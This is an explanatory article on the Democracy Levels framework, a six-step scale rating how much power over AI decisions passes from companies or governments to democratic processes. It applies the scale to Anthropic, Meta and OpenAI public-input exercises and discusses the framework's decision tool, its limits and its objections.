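# Democracy Levels for AI: a graded framework for democratic control of AI decisions

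## What the framework is and the terms it uses

Democracy Levels is a six-step scale that describes how much of the power over an AI decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process. It runs from L0, where the company or government decides alone, to L5, where democratic bodies make the decisions and also control when and how to make them. Aviv Ovadya, founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a Californian nonprofit, published the scale with co-authors in 2024. A longer version, published in 2025, includes one tool for choosing a step and another for judging whether a particular process is good enough to hold the power it would be given.

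By 2024 the leading AI companies had begun asking the public how AI models should behave. Meta had run Community Forums, Anthropic had trained a research model on principles that a sample of Americans supplied and evaluated, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had projects of their own. Any of these could be called democratic, but so could a survey that a company commissions and then ignores, or a vote that it has bound itself to obey. *Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), the first paper on the framework, noted that there was "no standard framework for evaluating such processes". When a company said it had "involved the public", outsiders had no agreed terms for how much power the public got.

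### The parts of a decision

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and needs rules on how it may persuade users, such as whether it may argue for a political candidate or flatter someone into a purchase. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to illustrate every level of its scale, and they can also illustrate the framework's terms.

At most companies, a policy team would write such rules without needing approval from anyone outside. That makes the company a *unilateral authority*, meaning a body that can decide within its scope without anyone else's approval. That scope can be limited. One example from Ovadya and colleagues is the finance committee of a US company's board, which the company's charter and bylaws confine to financial matters and which regulation and case law confine further. A regulator that writes persuasion rules for a whole industry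 can also be a unilateral authority, so the term doesn't imply private ownership or bad motives.

The *domain* is the set of decisions under assessment, here the rules on persuasion. A level applies to a domain, never to a whole organisation. A company might let the public settle its persuasion rules but decide alone whether to release a new model. A claim that a company "is at L2" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decisions it covers.

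A *democratic process* is a way of making collective decisions in which participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. This definition, taken from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, leaves open which kind of equality counts and which stage is essential. An election qualifies because each vote has the same weight, and a lottery for seats on a panel qualifies because each person has about the same chance of being chosen. An open online poll of a chatbot's users might also qualify because each response counts once, even though the respondents may be very different from the people affected by the chatbot's rules. The framework keeps the definition broad and covers such defects in a separate quality assessment with 13 dimensions.

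*Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) compares the main kinds of process by how they use people's attention. In an election, everyone gives a little attention to choosing a few representatives, who then give a lot. A referendum takes a little from everyone on each question. Open consultations draw on whoever cares most and has the time, which can include the businesses with the most to gain. A panel drawn by lottery takes a lot of attention from perhaps 40 to 500 people, and its main drawback is that almost everybody else has no part in it. The framework can rate any of these processes, but most of its examples are lottery panels, partly because a lottery can serve a population of any size, including one that crosses borders.

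Such a process starts from two inputs. One is the *remit*, the question the process must answer and any limits on the form of the answer. "What should the chatbot never do to change a user's mind?" is a remit, and so is "Choose one of these four draft policies", which leaves participants far less to decide. Whoever writes the remit holds much of the power, whatever happens afterwards. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation that commissions the process, a procedural trigger or an outside agenda-setting body may set the remit.

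The other input is the *constituent population*, the people on whose behalf the process decides. This population is hard to choose for persuasion rules. The company could choose its paying customers, the residents of one country, or everyone its chatbot might affect, including people who never use it but live and vote among those who do. Each choice gives a different panel and quite possibly different rules.

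Organisers then fill the panel by *sortition*, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. People who accept may differ from those who decline. Pay, childcare and similar support reduce this bias but don't remove it.

The best-known body of this type is the *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by sortition that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. An assembly on persuasion would first spend one to three weekends learning from researchers, advertisers, consumer groups and the company itself. It would then spend at least one more weekend working out proposals in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on them. A deliberative poll also draws its members by lottery and gives them time to learn, but they choose from a prepared list of options instead of drafting their own report, as assembly members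 usually do. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and related forums have been held worldwide.

A chatbot company has no particular skill at running a democratic process, so it would normally hire a *democratic infrastructure provider*, an outside organisation that runs the process for it, much as a county buys its voting system from a vendor. Involve in Britain and MASS LBP in Canada are examples. Ovadya and colleagues think this separation makes fraud harder and lets the provider apply what it learns from one client to the next. The provider still isn't fully independent, since the company pays it and may write its remit.

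The widest term is *democratic system*, which covers one or more democratic processes and the bodies and rules they interact with. For persuasion, this might consist of an annual assembly, the provider that runs it, an oversight body that checks whether the company followed through, and a procedure for writing the results into the company's model spec, its written statement of how its AI models should behave. Distinguishing the system from a single process is useful because a well-run assembly can be part of a poor system, such as one in which nobody checks what the company did with the assembly's report.

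### Control and access

In the AI industry "democratising AI" usually means something else: making AI cheap, open and available to as many people as possible. Ovadya and colleagues set that sense aside. By democratic AI they mean AI systems whose development, alignment and governance democratic systems have substantially influenced or directly controlled. ("Alignment" here is the work of making a model follow chosen goals and principles.)

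Public access to a model is separate from public control over it. If three employees set a model's persuasion rules and their company then released the model for anyone to download, those rules would still be at L0 on the scale. A company would rate far higher if it kept its model strictly private and charged a high price for it, but took its persuasion rules from a citizens' assembly whose decisions it could not veto.

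The two aims can even conflict. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), an earlier essay by Ovadya, points out that it may be impossible to stop people from retraining an openly released model to remove its built-in limits. An assembly's persuasion rules would then hold only for users who left them in place. Wide access has its own benefits, including easier research and less corporate control, but it doesn't show who made the rules.

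### Where it came from

The levels grew out of a proposal for social media. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Ovadya argued that companies such as Facebook should hand their most divisive policy questions to citizens' assemblies. The paper's example is which political advertisements Facebook should allow in the United States, and with what targeting. Facebook's chief executive would give a lump sum to an impartial organisation, which would assemble about 100 people by lottery. The company would also promise in advance how it would respond to the assembly's recommendations. It might agree to adopt every recommendation that won more than, say, 70% of the vote, or only to explain in detail why it had rejected any that won more than 50%. The first promise would give the assembly much more power than the second, and the levels later put such differences on a scale.

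Ovadya worked with Twitter on a pilot, which stalled when the company was sold in 2022. The 2023 essay applied the argument to AI. It called for investment in "democratic infrastructure", meaning the organisations, methods and tools that make such processes possible at short notice, and described a hypothetical AI company that convened an assembly every quarter to update the principles behind its models. It also used the term "democracy-as-a-service" for outside providers.

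*Democracy Levels for AI* appeared in late 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with eight authors. *Democratic AI is Possible* appeared in 2025, with fourteen authors, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another large conference in the field. The 2025 paper kept the six levels, reorganised the dimensions of quality and added the two tools. The *Levels Decision Tool* is a list of questions for choosing which level to aim for, and the *Democratic System Card* is a form for describing and assessing a democratic system. ICML accepted the paper as a position paper, a category for arguments about what a field should do, so it is not an experimental validation of the scale.

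The AI & Democracy Foundation maintains the framework and keeps current versions of both tools online. These may come to differ from the published versions, so assessors should state which version they used.

Some of the authors have ties to the subject of their ratings. Two of the fourteen, Smitha Milli and Manon Revel, gave Meta's AI research laboratory as their affiliation, and the framework is used to rate Meta's Community Forums. Eight of the fourteen are on the team list on the AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page, and the foundation says it has supported Meta and OpenAI in pilots. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* discloses that Ovadya advised OpenAI's grant programme for democratic processes. Three of the eight also have links to organisations that supply such processes or tools for them: Ovadya and Kyle Redman to newDemocracy, which runs deliberations for governments, and Andrew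 Konya to Remesh, whose software collects and compares group opinion. Many of the people who drew up the scale therefore have an interest in wider use of the processes it measures. These ties do not seem to have inflated Meta's rating. The forums are rated near the bottom because Meta had promised only to respond to the results, and according to the rating, its response could have had more substance. The definitions are public, so a sceptical reader can redo the rating.

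### The ladder and the self-driving car

The framework borrows from two older kinds of scale. One is the ladder of citizen participation, which goes back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a study of US federal programmes for urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities. Officials at the time praised "citizen participation" but often conceded very little, and Arnstein wanted to cut through the "misleading euphemisms". The two lowest of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but those in power keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs. Partnership lets them negotiate, while delegated power and citizen control let them hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

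Like Arnstein's ladder, the lower steps of Democracy Levels separate advice from decision. Both judge participation by who could decide, rather than by how many people took part or how pleasant it was. Arnstein designed the ladder to provoke and treated consultation without power as a kind of fraud, whereas Ovadya and colleagues accept that advice is the right amount of participation for some decisions. Arnstein also wanted power for the "have-nots", who hold a majority of seats or full control on the top rungs. Sortition instead gives poor people seats in proportion to their numbers, which in most countries leaves them a minority on the panel.

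The numbering resembles the scale that SAE International, a professional body for engineers, uses to grade driving automation, from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle can do all of it. Ovadya and colleagues cite the SAE scale as a particular inspiration because both scales track a shift of power and responsibility from a single authority (a driver or an AI company) to a new kind of decision-making system. They also took from it the practice of defining each level by which roles have been transferred. Their framework has five roles, from informing a decision to governing the whole arrangement, and the level depends on how many of them the democratic system performs. This makes a rating easier to check than a general impression of how "participatory" a company is.

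The car comparison also shows the danger of handing over control too early. Nobody should let a car drive itself before it is able to, and a binding vote by a badly informed panel could similarly lock a company into bad persuasion rules. The comparison fails on motive, because a driver usually loses nothing by letting the car take over, while a company that gives up control of its persuasion rules may lose money and so has a reason to take control back.

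Ovadya and colleagues also draw on the history of government. English monarchs once summoned parliaments when they needed support for a particular decision. Over centuries, these meetings became a permanent institution, and the monarch's power shrank to almost nothing. Regional governments in Belgium have made a similar but smaller and much faster change, from one-off citizens' panels to permanent citizens' bodies.

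### What has to fit together, and who it is for

To use the framework, someone has to match three things. The *context* is the decision and its circumstances, such as how contested persuasion rules are, how quickly the company needs them, and whether anyone trusts it to write them alone. The *level* is the amount of power to transfer. The *system* is the arrangement that will hold this power. The Levels Decision Tool helps to choose a target level based on the context, and the Democratic System Card then helps to check whether a given system can handle that level in that context. For example, a panel that meets for one weekend in one language may be adequate for advising on a chatbot sold in one country, but it would be a poor choice to set binding rules for users everywhere.

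The framework has three intended uses. One is to give researchers, funders and providers milestones for their field, such as a first binding assembly on some part of a model's behaviour. This use treats moving up the levels as progress, which is in slight tension with the foundation's own account of the scale. Sobieski (2025), summarising the framework's website for a civic-technology mailing list, reports that the scale describes arrangements without prescribing a level, and that a robust system at a lower level is preferable to a fragile one at a higher level.

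The framework can help companies and regulators judge how much of a decision to hand over to a democratic process when many people will resent any outcome.

Outside critics can use the framework to judge how democratic an AI decision was. For example, a journalist who hears that users "helped to write" a chatbot's persuasion rules can find out whether the company was free to discard what the users wrote.

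## Placing a decision on the scale from L0 to L5

The five roles that Ovadya and colleagues use to define the levels are informing a decision, specifying the options, making the decision, starting the process, and metagovernance, which means deciding when and how to use democratic processes at all. At L0 a company or other unilateral authority performs all five. Each higher level passes one more role to a democratic process. For rules on how a chatbot may persuade its users, the levels look like this:

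| Level | Role that passes to the democratic process | Who settles the persuasion rules |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | Informing | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company works out what rules to draw from them. |
| L2 | Specifying options | An assembly writes the rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a process, or on criteria, that it fixed beforehand. |
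| L3 | Making the decision | The assembly's rules take effect and the company has no veto. The one exception is a rule that a pre-established process finds infeasible. |
| L4 | Starting the process | A binding assembly meets every year, or before each deployment of a newly trained model, whether or not the company wants one at that moment. |
| L5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when assemblies meet and how they work. |

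### The questions, in order

An assessor should first identify which authority holds the power and which domain is being assessed. "How the model behaves" is too vague to rate, but "the persuasion rules in the model spec for the company's consumer chatbot" is specific enough. It helps to choose the domain before looking at the process, because almost any company could find a domain small enough to earn a high level.

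A decision is at L1 or above if the output of a democratic process informed it. However, Ovadya and colleagues also give a more detailed scale for how far a company has committed itself, and on that scale L1 requires a promise in advance to respond to the result. A company that convened an assembly and used its report, but never said so in public, would meet only the first criterion. "L1 at most" is a fair rating for such cases.

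At L2, the process has to produce text that the company could adopt as written, and the company has to adopt it by default. "Respect users' autonomy" fails the first requirement, because somebody still has to decide what it means for flattery or political argument. "Never argue for a candidate unless the user asks for the arguments" meets it. The second requirement means that a proposal becomes a rule if the company does nothing, whereas at L1 it lapses. The company may still veto the text on grounds fixed beforehand. If it chooses the grounds after reading the result, the decision is at L1, even if the company explains its reasons well.

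At L3 the company can no longer refuse the assembly's rules. It can still limit what it agrees to, for example by making the rules binding for only two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark. The commitment may also cover just one assembly, so a company that dislikes the first set of persuasion rules has to obey them but doesn't have to convene a second assembly.

At L4, a preset condition starts the democratic process, so the company no longer decides when to start it. The company still chooses the condition and the domain, but at L5 it gives up those choices too. Separate panels chosen by lottery might then set the agenda, write the rules and review the procedure.

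The rating is the last level reached before the first "no".

### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. The organisers sought a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people with no familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per person. Polis identified two opinion groups, and the organisers kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus in both. Anthropic then trained a small research model on the resulting "public constitution" and compared it with a model trained on principles that its own employees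 had curated.

Ovadya and colleagues call this "arguably" a move from L0 to L1, with a few aspects closer to L2. The public's statements shaped a real training run, but staff made many judgment calls between the votes and the final text. After moderation left 275 statements, the team removed duplicates and merged similar ideas, partly to keep the list close in length to the in-house constitution's 58 principles. They reworded statements such as "The AI should not do X" into instructions for comparing two responses. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better.

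To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to promise, before anyone voted, to train its commercial model on the public constitution unless the result failed some stated test. It would also have needed a fixed way of turning statements into principles. The team considered one, a template that would have inserted each public statement unchanged into a standard instruction, but preferred to stay close to a style it knew worked. L3 would have required the same promise with no veto, only a feasibility check. Such a check is useful, since early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses until the engineers rebalanced the training.

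Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models as co-authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that the 79-page document does not mention the 2023 experiment, and sums up the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides". The experiment may still have influenced the constitution indirectly. But consulting outside reviewers is not a democratic process, and on the published record the 2026 constitution is at L0.

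Abiri also argues that Anthropic had already shown that public input works and produces different results. The evidence that the results differ is mixed. The two constitutions of 2023 overlapped by roughly 50% in concepts and values, but the models trained on them differed much less. People found the models equally helpful and harmless, and the one clear difference was that the model trained on the public's constitution showed somewhat less social bias.

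### Meta's two bodies

Meta's Oversight Board is a body of appointed members that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues rate its power over those posts at L4, within a very small remit. On broader policy the Board only makes recommendations, which is L1. It could therefore overturn Meta's decision on one manipulative post, but could only recommend changing the rule that allowed the post.

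Ovadya and colleagues also rate the Board below L1 for representation, since it was not designed to mirror the population that Meta's policies affect. This makes the L4 harder to interpret, because a level is supposed to show how much power a *democratic* process holds. The Board counts as democratic only on a loose reading that requires just that members decide as equals, which would also include the directors of most companies. Anyone who quotes the L4 should also quote the representation rating.

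The Community Forums have almost the opposite profile to the Board's. Meta's forum on AI rated above L1 for representation, but its participants had less power than the Board has over a single post. Meta promised only to respond to their conclusions, which rates L1. If Meta had promised to adopt the conclusions unless it overrode them through a procedure set out beforehand, the forum would have moved towards L2. These ratings date from 2024 and would need revising if Meta's promises changed.

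### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

The same questions apply to an exercise that OpenAI reported in August 2025. The rating given here, L1 at most, is based on the framework's definitions but does not come from Ovadya and colleagues.

According to *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to draft changes to the spec. After an internal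 review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others, and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility".

Public input informed the spec, so there is a case for L1, but not for L2. Participants judged responses that OpenAI had chosen, but they didn't draft any rules, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Their input didn't take effect by default either. OpenAI adds that changes to rules higher in the spec's hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the most powerful rules.

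OpenAI held back from bigger changes because people who judge one response at a time can't easily see whether a permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation, and because it wanted more deliberation and expert input first. These reasons may well justify staying at L1, but they don't raise the rating.

The rating is "at most" L1 because the stricter test for L1 requires a promise to respond, and in an earlier post about the spec OpenAI said only that it wanted to "consider" much broader public input. In its account of its approach to the spec, OpenAI lists collective alignment among its "public feedback mechanisms", a fair description of L1.

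The 80% figure measures whether people liked what the spec appeared to require, not how democratically the spec was written. A company that wrote its spec alone could score 100% at L0 if it guessed public opinion perfectly. The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how this model interpreted the spec, which could have increased agreement.

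### Pledges made in 2026

A lab could reach L2 or L3 by committing in advance to adopt what the public decides. The most prominent pledges of autumn 2026 do not do this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) object that evaluators engaged by the labs would be judging against limits the labs define. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments.

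*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes two other arrangements, neither of which Austin considers democratic. One is a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House. The other is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and will fund. Outside testing and shared incident reports may make AI safer, but experts and executives carry them out, so the decisions stay at L0. Some lab may have made a smaller or less public commitment to a democratic decision. A reader can check such a claim by asking for the text of the promise and seeing whether it is dated before the result.

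### How ratings go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to rate an organisation instead of a domain. Meta's Oversight Board has power over individual posts, but "Meta is at L4" would be false for nearly everything Meta decides.

Another danger is the feasibility exception at L3, which is needed because no vote can make a company do what is technically impossible or illegal. Suppose an assembly rules that the chatbot must not use a person's earlier conversations to persuade them, and the company replies that it can't separate those conversations from the rest of the model's memory. That might be true, or the separation might just be expensive or make the product sell less well. If the company alone judges what is feasible, and does so after seeing the rule, it has a veto, and the decision belongs at L1. A genuine exception would list the permitted obstacles in advance and have someone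 outside the company judge whether they apply. It would also help to send a rejected rule back to the assembly for revision.

The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI show that this line can be hard to draw. In the 2023 experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project removed "technically infeasible" statements using criteria set beforehand, though Anthropic admits some of the calls were subjective. OpenAI's phrase "principle or feasibility" is much broader, because a company can object to almost anything on principle.

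A binding vote by a badly informed panel is at a higher level (L3) than a well-run advisory assembly (L1), so people are also mistaken when they treat a level as a grade for quality.

Once these errors are avoided, the scale is good at exposing overclaiming. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the gap between what rulers profess and what they do has often driven democracy forward, because critics can hold rulers to what they profess. Anthropic, for instance, wrote that members of the public may have "collectively directed the behavior of a language model". This is defensible for the research model, and Anthropic published the judgment calls that qualify it, but it would be badly wrong as a claim about the Claude that customers use. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the experiment, starts from a growing consensus that developers should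 not be the "sole deciders" of how language models behave. When a developer only consults the public, as at L1, it is still the sole decider.

### Whether the steps are cumulative

The scale rests on the assumption that power is handed over in a fixed order, so that any process that starts automatically also produces binding results. East Belgium is a counterexample. Its German-speaking Community has a parliament with powers over areas such as health and education, which set up a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. For this test, the parliament counts as the unilateral authority, although voters elect it.

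According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), the council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served on a citizens' panel. It chooses topics, sets the size and timetable of each new panel, and monitors what happens to the recommendations. Parliament must debate these recommendations twice within a year, but neither it nor the government has to carry them out. Clarenne's *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective* likewise concludes that the decree gives the panels new procedural rights in their dealings with Parliament but no power to make decisions.

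So the council can start processes, but their results are not binding. It performs the fourth role and a little of the fifth, while Parliament keeps the third. This arrangement fits none of the six definitions. It falls short of L4, which requires binding decisions. It doesn't match L1 either, because Ovadya and colleagues define L1 as covering processes that the authority starts when it likes, on a question it chooses, and here the council chooses most of the questions. The best available rating is "L1, with the power to start processes", though a list of the roles transferred is more accurate than any single number.

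The council doesn't fully control the agenda. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an amended decree requires at least one topic to come from the Bureau of Parliament, where the political groups set the parliamentary agenda. The plan for one to three panels a year also changed, to five per legislative term. Parliament can evidently rewrite the system's rules, a power it would have given up at L5.

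Even so, the power to start a process and follow it up seems to matter a lot. Velghe and colleagues consider it the main source of the citizens' sense of ownership, and they credit the decree that makes the process mandatory with securing its survival beyond the next elections. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, in whole or in modified form. The care panel made 14 recommendations, and 7 had an effect, such as scholarships for nursing students. These counts don't show what the government would have done anyway, and Velghe and colleagues note that some early recommendations asked for things that partly existed already. But an AI company that had to convene a panel on its persuasion rules every year and answer it in public could come under more pressure than one that had obeyed a single binding vote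 and never held another, even though the scale would put the second company two levels higher.

### Rights, law and contestation

Some critics object to measuring democracy by who makes the decisions, because democracy also requires human rights, the rule of law, equality before the law and freedom of expression. A majority can vote to take these away even when its procedures are flawless. Others find the scale too close to participatory ideals, because they think democracy is mainly about electing representatives or, as "agonistic" theorists hold, about keeping conflict open between opponents who will never fully agree.

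"Democracy Levels for AI" acknowledges that democracy is more than collective decision-making, especially in nation states, which other frameworks already assess. Its levels measure only the transfer of power from a unilateral authority to the people concerned. The paper treats this transfer as a necessary part of democracy, if not always a sufficient one, and an assessor can look for it in a company or an AI model as well as in a government. Rival theories of democracy each describe some process by which people decide together, so the levels can rate that process too.

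The reply successfully defends a narrow measure, but it also means that a high level offers little protection to anyone the majority dislikes. Suppose a binding assembly allowed a chatbot to use religious guilt to sell things to members of a small sect. The decision would still be at L3. The feasibility exception covers legal obstacles, so the law might stop the practice in countries that forbid it. Elsewhere the sect would need a right of appeal, which the definitions of L1 to L4 don't require. L5 calls for checks and balances, but its definition doesn't specify which rights they should protect.

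## Deciding how much power to hand over

Ovadya and colleagues leave open which AI decisions should be democratic. They think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the resources a democratic process requires.

Some rules on how a chatbot may persuade its users meet these conditions better than others. Someone who dislikes flattery can switch to a different chatbot, although this may take some trouble. But if a chatbot sways a million voters, people who have never used it must live with the election result. A company might reasonably keep control of its rules on flattery and hand over control of its rules on political persuasion.

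Most of the decisions that Ovadya and colleagues suggest handing over are larger than this. Regulators could hand over decisions about limits on relationships between people and AI, or about whether AI agents may be legal persons, take part in the economy or replace human workers. AI companies could hand over decisions about safety thresholds for releasing more capable models, major changes to models that many people depend on for money or emotional support, and the structures and incentives that influential labs adopt. Ovadya and colleagues also include decisions that AI systems make while running large infrastructure. An assembly could not vote on every switching decision in a power grid, so the public would presumably set the priorities and leave the system to apply them.

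### The Levels Decision Tool

The Levels Decision Tool asks questions about a decision's context. Arrows show whether a "yes" to each question is a reason to aim for a higher level, a lower one, or either, depending on the circumstances. These arrows can disappear or change when text is copied from the PDF, so it is safer to use the PDF itself or the online version.

| Group of questions | Reasons to aim higher | Reasons to aim lower | Could go either way |
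|---|---|---|---|
| General trust and legitimacy | The authority needs trust, or others distrust it whatever it decides; the public has a lot at stake | The matter is private, technical or operational | Experts disagree; the impact on the public is limited |
| External stakeholders | Powerful groups disagree; their conflict encourages inaction; a respected process could reduce criticism | | |
| Internal stakeholders | Staff disagree, want to benefit the public, or are used to deciding together; the organisation needs a mandate to change its values | | The organisation is hierarchical; its teams work closely together |
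| Government risk | Concentrated power could provoke a backlash; politicians demand something the public opposes; oversight is limited | The law is already clear | Scrutiny is high; regulation is complex |
| Collective intelligence | Diverse views or local knowledge would help; uncertainty is high | The decision has complex interdependencies | |
| Viability | | There are structural, legal, technical or physical obstacles | There are political obstacles |
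| Resources | Funding matches the decision's importance; money is available every year (L4 and L5 only) | | |
| Speed | | The decision is an emergency response | The decision is time-critical |
| Adaptability | | Conditions may change quickly | |
| Novelty | | | Handing over such a decision is new |

Some of the answers in the last column count both for and against handing over power. In a hierarchical company, the chief executive can hand over power more easily, but the company may respect the result less. A company that moves first may win admiration and press coverage, but it also takes unknown risks. Intense scrutiny can make early action worthwhile because regulators may reward it, unless they have no experience of democratic processes and so give it little weight.

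The tool has no weights or scoring rule. Each arrow shows a direction but not how far to move, so a user can't tell from the arrows whether a set of answers calls for L1 or L3. Counting the arrows would make this worse, since six questions cover a company's internal stakeholders and only two cover speed. In an emergency, one answer about speed should probably outweigh all six about stakeholders.

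Many of the questions also concern the interests of the organisation that would give up power, so campaigners can use the tool to find arguments that might persuade a company. But a company with a good reputation, contented staff and no fear of regulators would find few selfish reasons to aim for a high level of democratic control, even if its decision put outsiders in serious danger. It therefore makes sense to check the three moral conditions first and then use the tool to work out what is practical.

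### Setting a safety threshold

In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. The company set the standard by itself and also judged that it had not yet met it, so the decision was at L0.

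The delay concerned training and a release threshold applies to a finished model, but both require somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a lab in Anthropic's position considered handing over control of its release threshold. The three conditions are easy to meet in this case. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it and can't opt out of the risk.

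The answers to several of the tool's questions also support a higher level. The public has a lot at stake, uncertainty is high, and investors, customers and safety campaigners want different things. Trust in Anthropic is also disputed. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI safety, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even the standard Anthropic holds up for the industry is "woefully inadequate". A threshold that Anthropic chose alone, however carefully, would be unlikely to satisfy such critics.

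Other answers favor handing over less power. A threshold depends on technical tests, security measures and what rival labs are doing, and these interact in complicated ways. Some of the evidence may be too dangerous to show to a panel. Models also improve so fast that last year's threshold may no longer make sense. An assembly takes time to recruit and then meets over several weekends, so a lab starting from nothing would struggle to hold one within a six-week delay.

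Two careful users could look at these answers, agree about how fast AI is changing, and still choose different levels. One might choose L1, reasoning that the subject is too technical and changes too fast for a binding vote, so an assembly should advise and the lab should respond in public. The other might choose L4 because, according to the tool, repeated or adaptive processes can cope with rapid change. An assembly that met every year, or before each major release, could keep its threshold up to date.

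They might come closer if they split the domain. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, while engineers and outside testers decided whether a given model was within that limit. L2 would be a sensible first target for the assembly's part. The lab could commit beforehand to veto the assembly's threshold only to set a more cautious one. This would protect the public if the assembly underestimated a danger, and would prevent the lab from using the veto to release a model early.

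### Withdrawing a model in an emergency

Suppose a lab learns that criminals are using its newest model to break into hospital computers. Patients are third parties who can't opt out, and some may die. The decision about how to respond meets the moral conditions about as well as the release threshold does, but people would die while the lab waited for a democratic process. In the tool, an emergency response is a reason to aim for a lower level, and few people would object if the lab decided at L0 to switch the model off immediately.

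However, the lab might leave the model running to avoid losing customers. An assembly could guard against this by deciding in advance what kinds of harm require withdrawal, how soon the lab must act, and what it owes to people who depend on the model. It could also put a time limit on withdrawals, so that the lab had to justify keeping a model offline after the danger had passed. Without such limits, a lab could take back powers it had given away by claiming there was an emergency.

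Careful users can disagree here as well. The tool treats time-critical decisions as a case that could go either way, partly because an L4 process can specify how to respond to situations that recur. A user who expects several such incidents a year might aim for L4 and see the employee who switches the model off as carrying out the assembly's decision. A user who expects each crisis to be different would choose L0, since no rule written in advance would fit. For both users, writing down whether they are rating the rule or its use in a particular incident matters more than the level they choose.

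### Why a company or government might agree

Some decisions will anger people whatever the outcome, so a company may put them off. A process the opposing sides respect can end the delay and deflect some of the criticism. It can also help a company or regulator resist pressure. If a minister demands that a chatbot speak well of the government, a company bound by an assembly's rules can truthfully say it has no power to agree. A company that has given up some power may also look like a less urgent target for antitrust action.

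Hiring may be another reason to hand over power. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Other companies then take more interest in the practice. A binding assembly could spread the same way if enough recruits cared about it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think will get them the job, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people.

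Most of these benefits depend on what outsiders believe. A company could get many of them from a well-publicised consultation it was free to ignore, so self-interest alone will often lead to L1. The benefits that come from being unable to give in to pressure require a real commitment.

### Objections

Libertarians object that people are the best judges of their own interests and should choose their own AI, so long as they don't harm others. Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions, but make exceptions for effects on society or third parties, and for cases where what people do differs from what they would want after reflection. They add that switching between AI systems is often hard, especially when a system is built into a product. The exception for third parties is the most convincing. The exception for what people would want after reflection needs more care, because it could let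 an assembly ban a chatbot's flattery even for users who recognize it and enjoy it.

Another objection is that governments should simply regulate AI, because companies have dealt so badly with the social effects of their products. Ovadya and colleagues want regulation too, but argue that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, that AI crosses borders, and that some politicians want to concentrate power in their own hands. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as slow, but still wants legislation. Lotz reports a proposal for federal rules covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

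Speed is a weak argument for assemblies in particular, because a company's own managers can decide even faster. An elected parliament also has a stronger claim to speak for its country than a panel convened by a company. The better arguments for assemblies are that no parliament represents everyone a global model affects, and that regulators can also hand decisions to assemblies.

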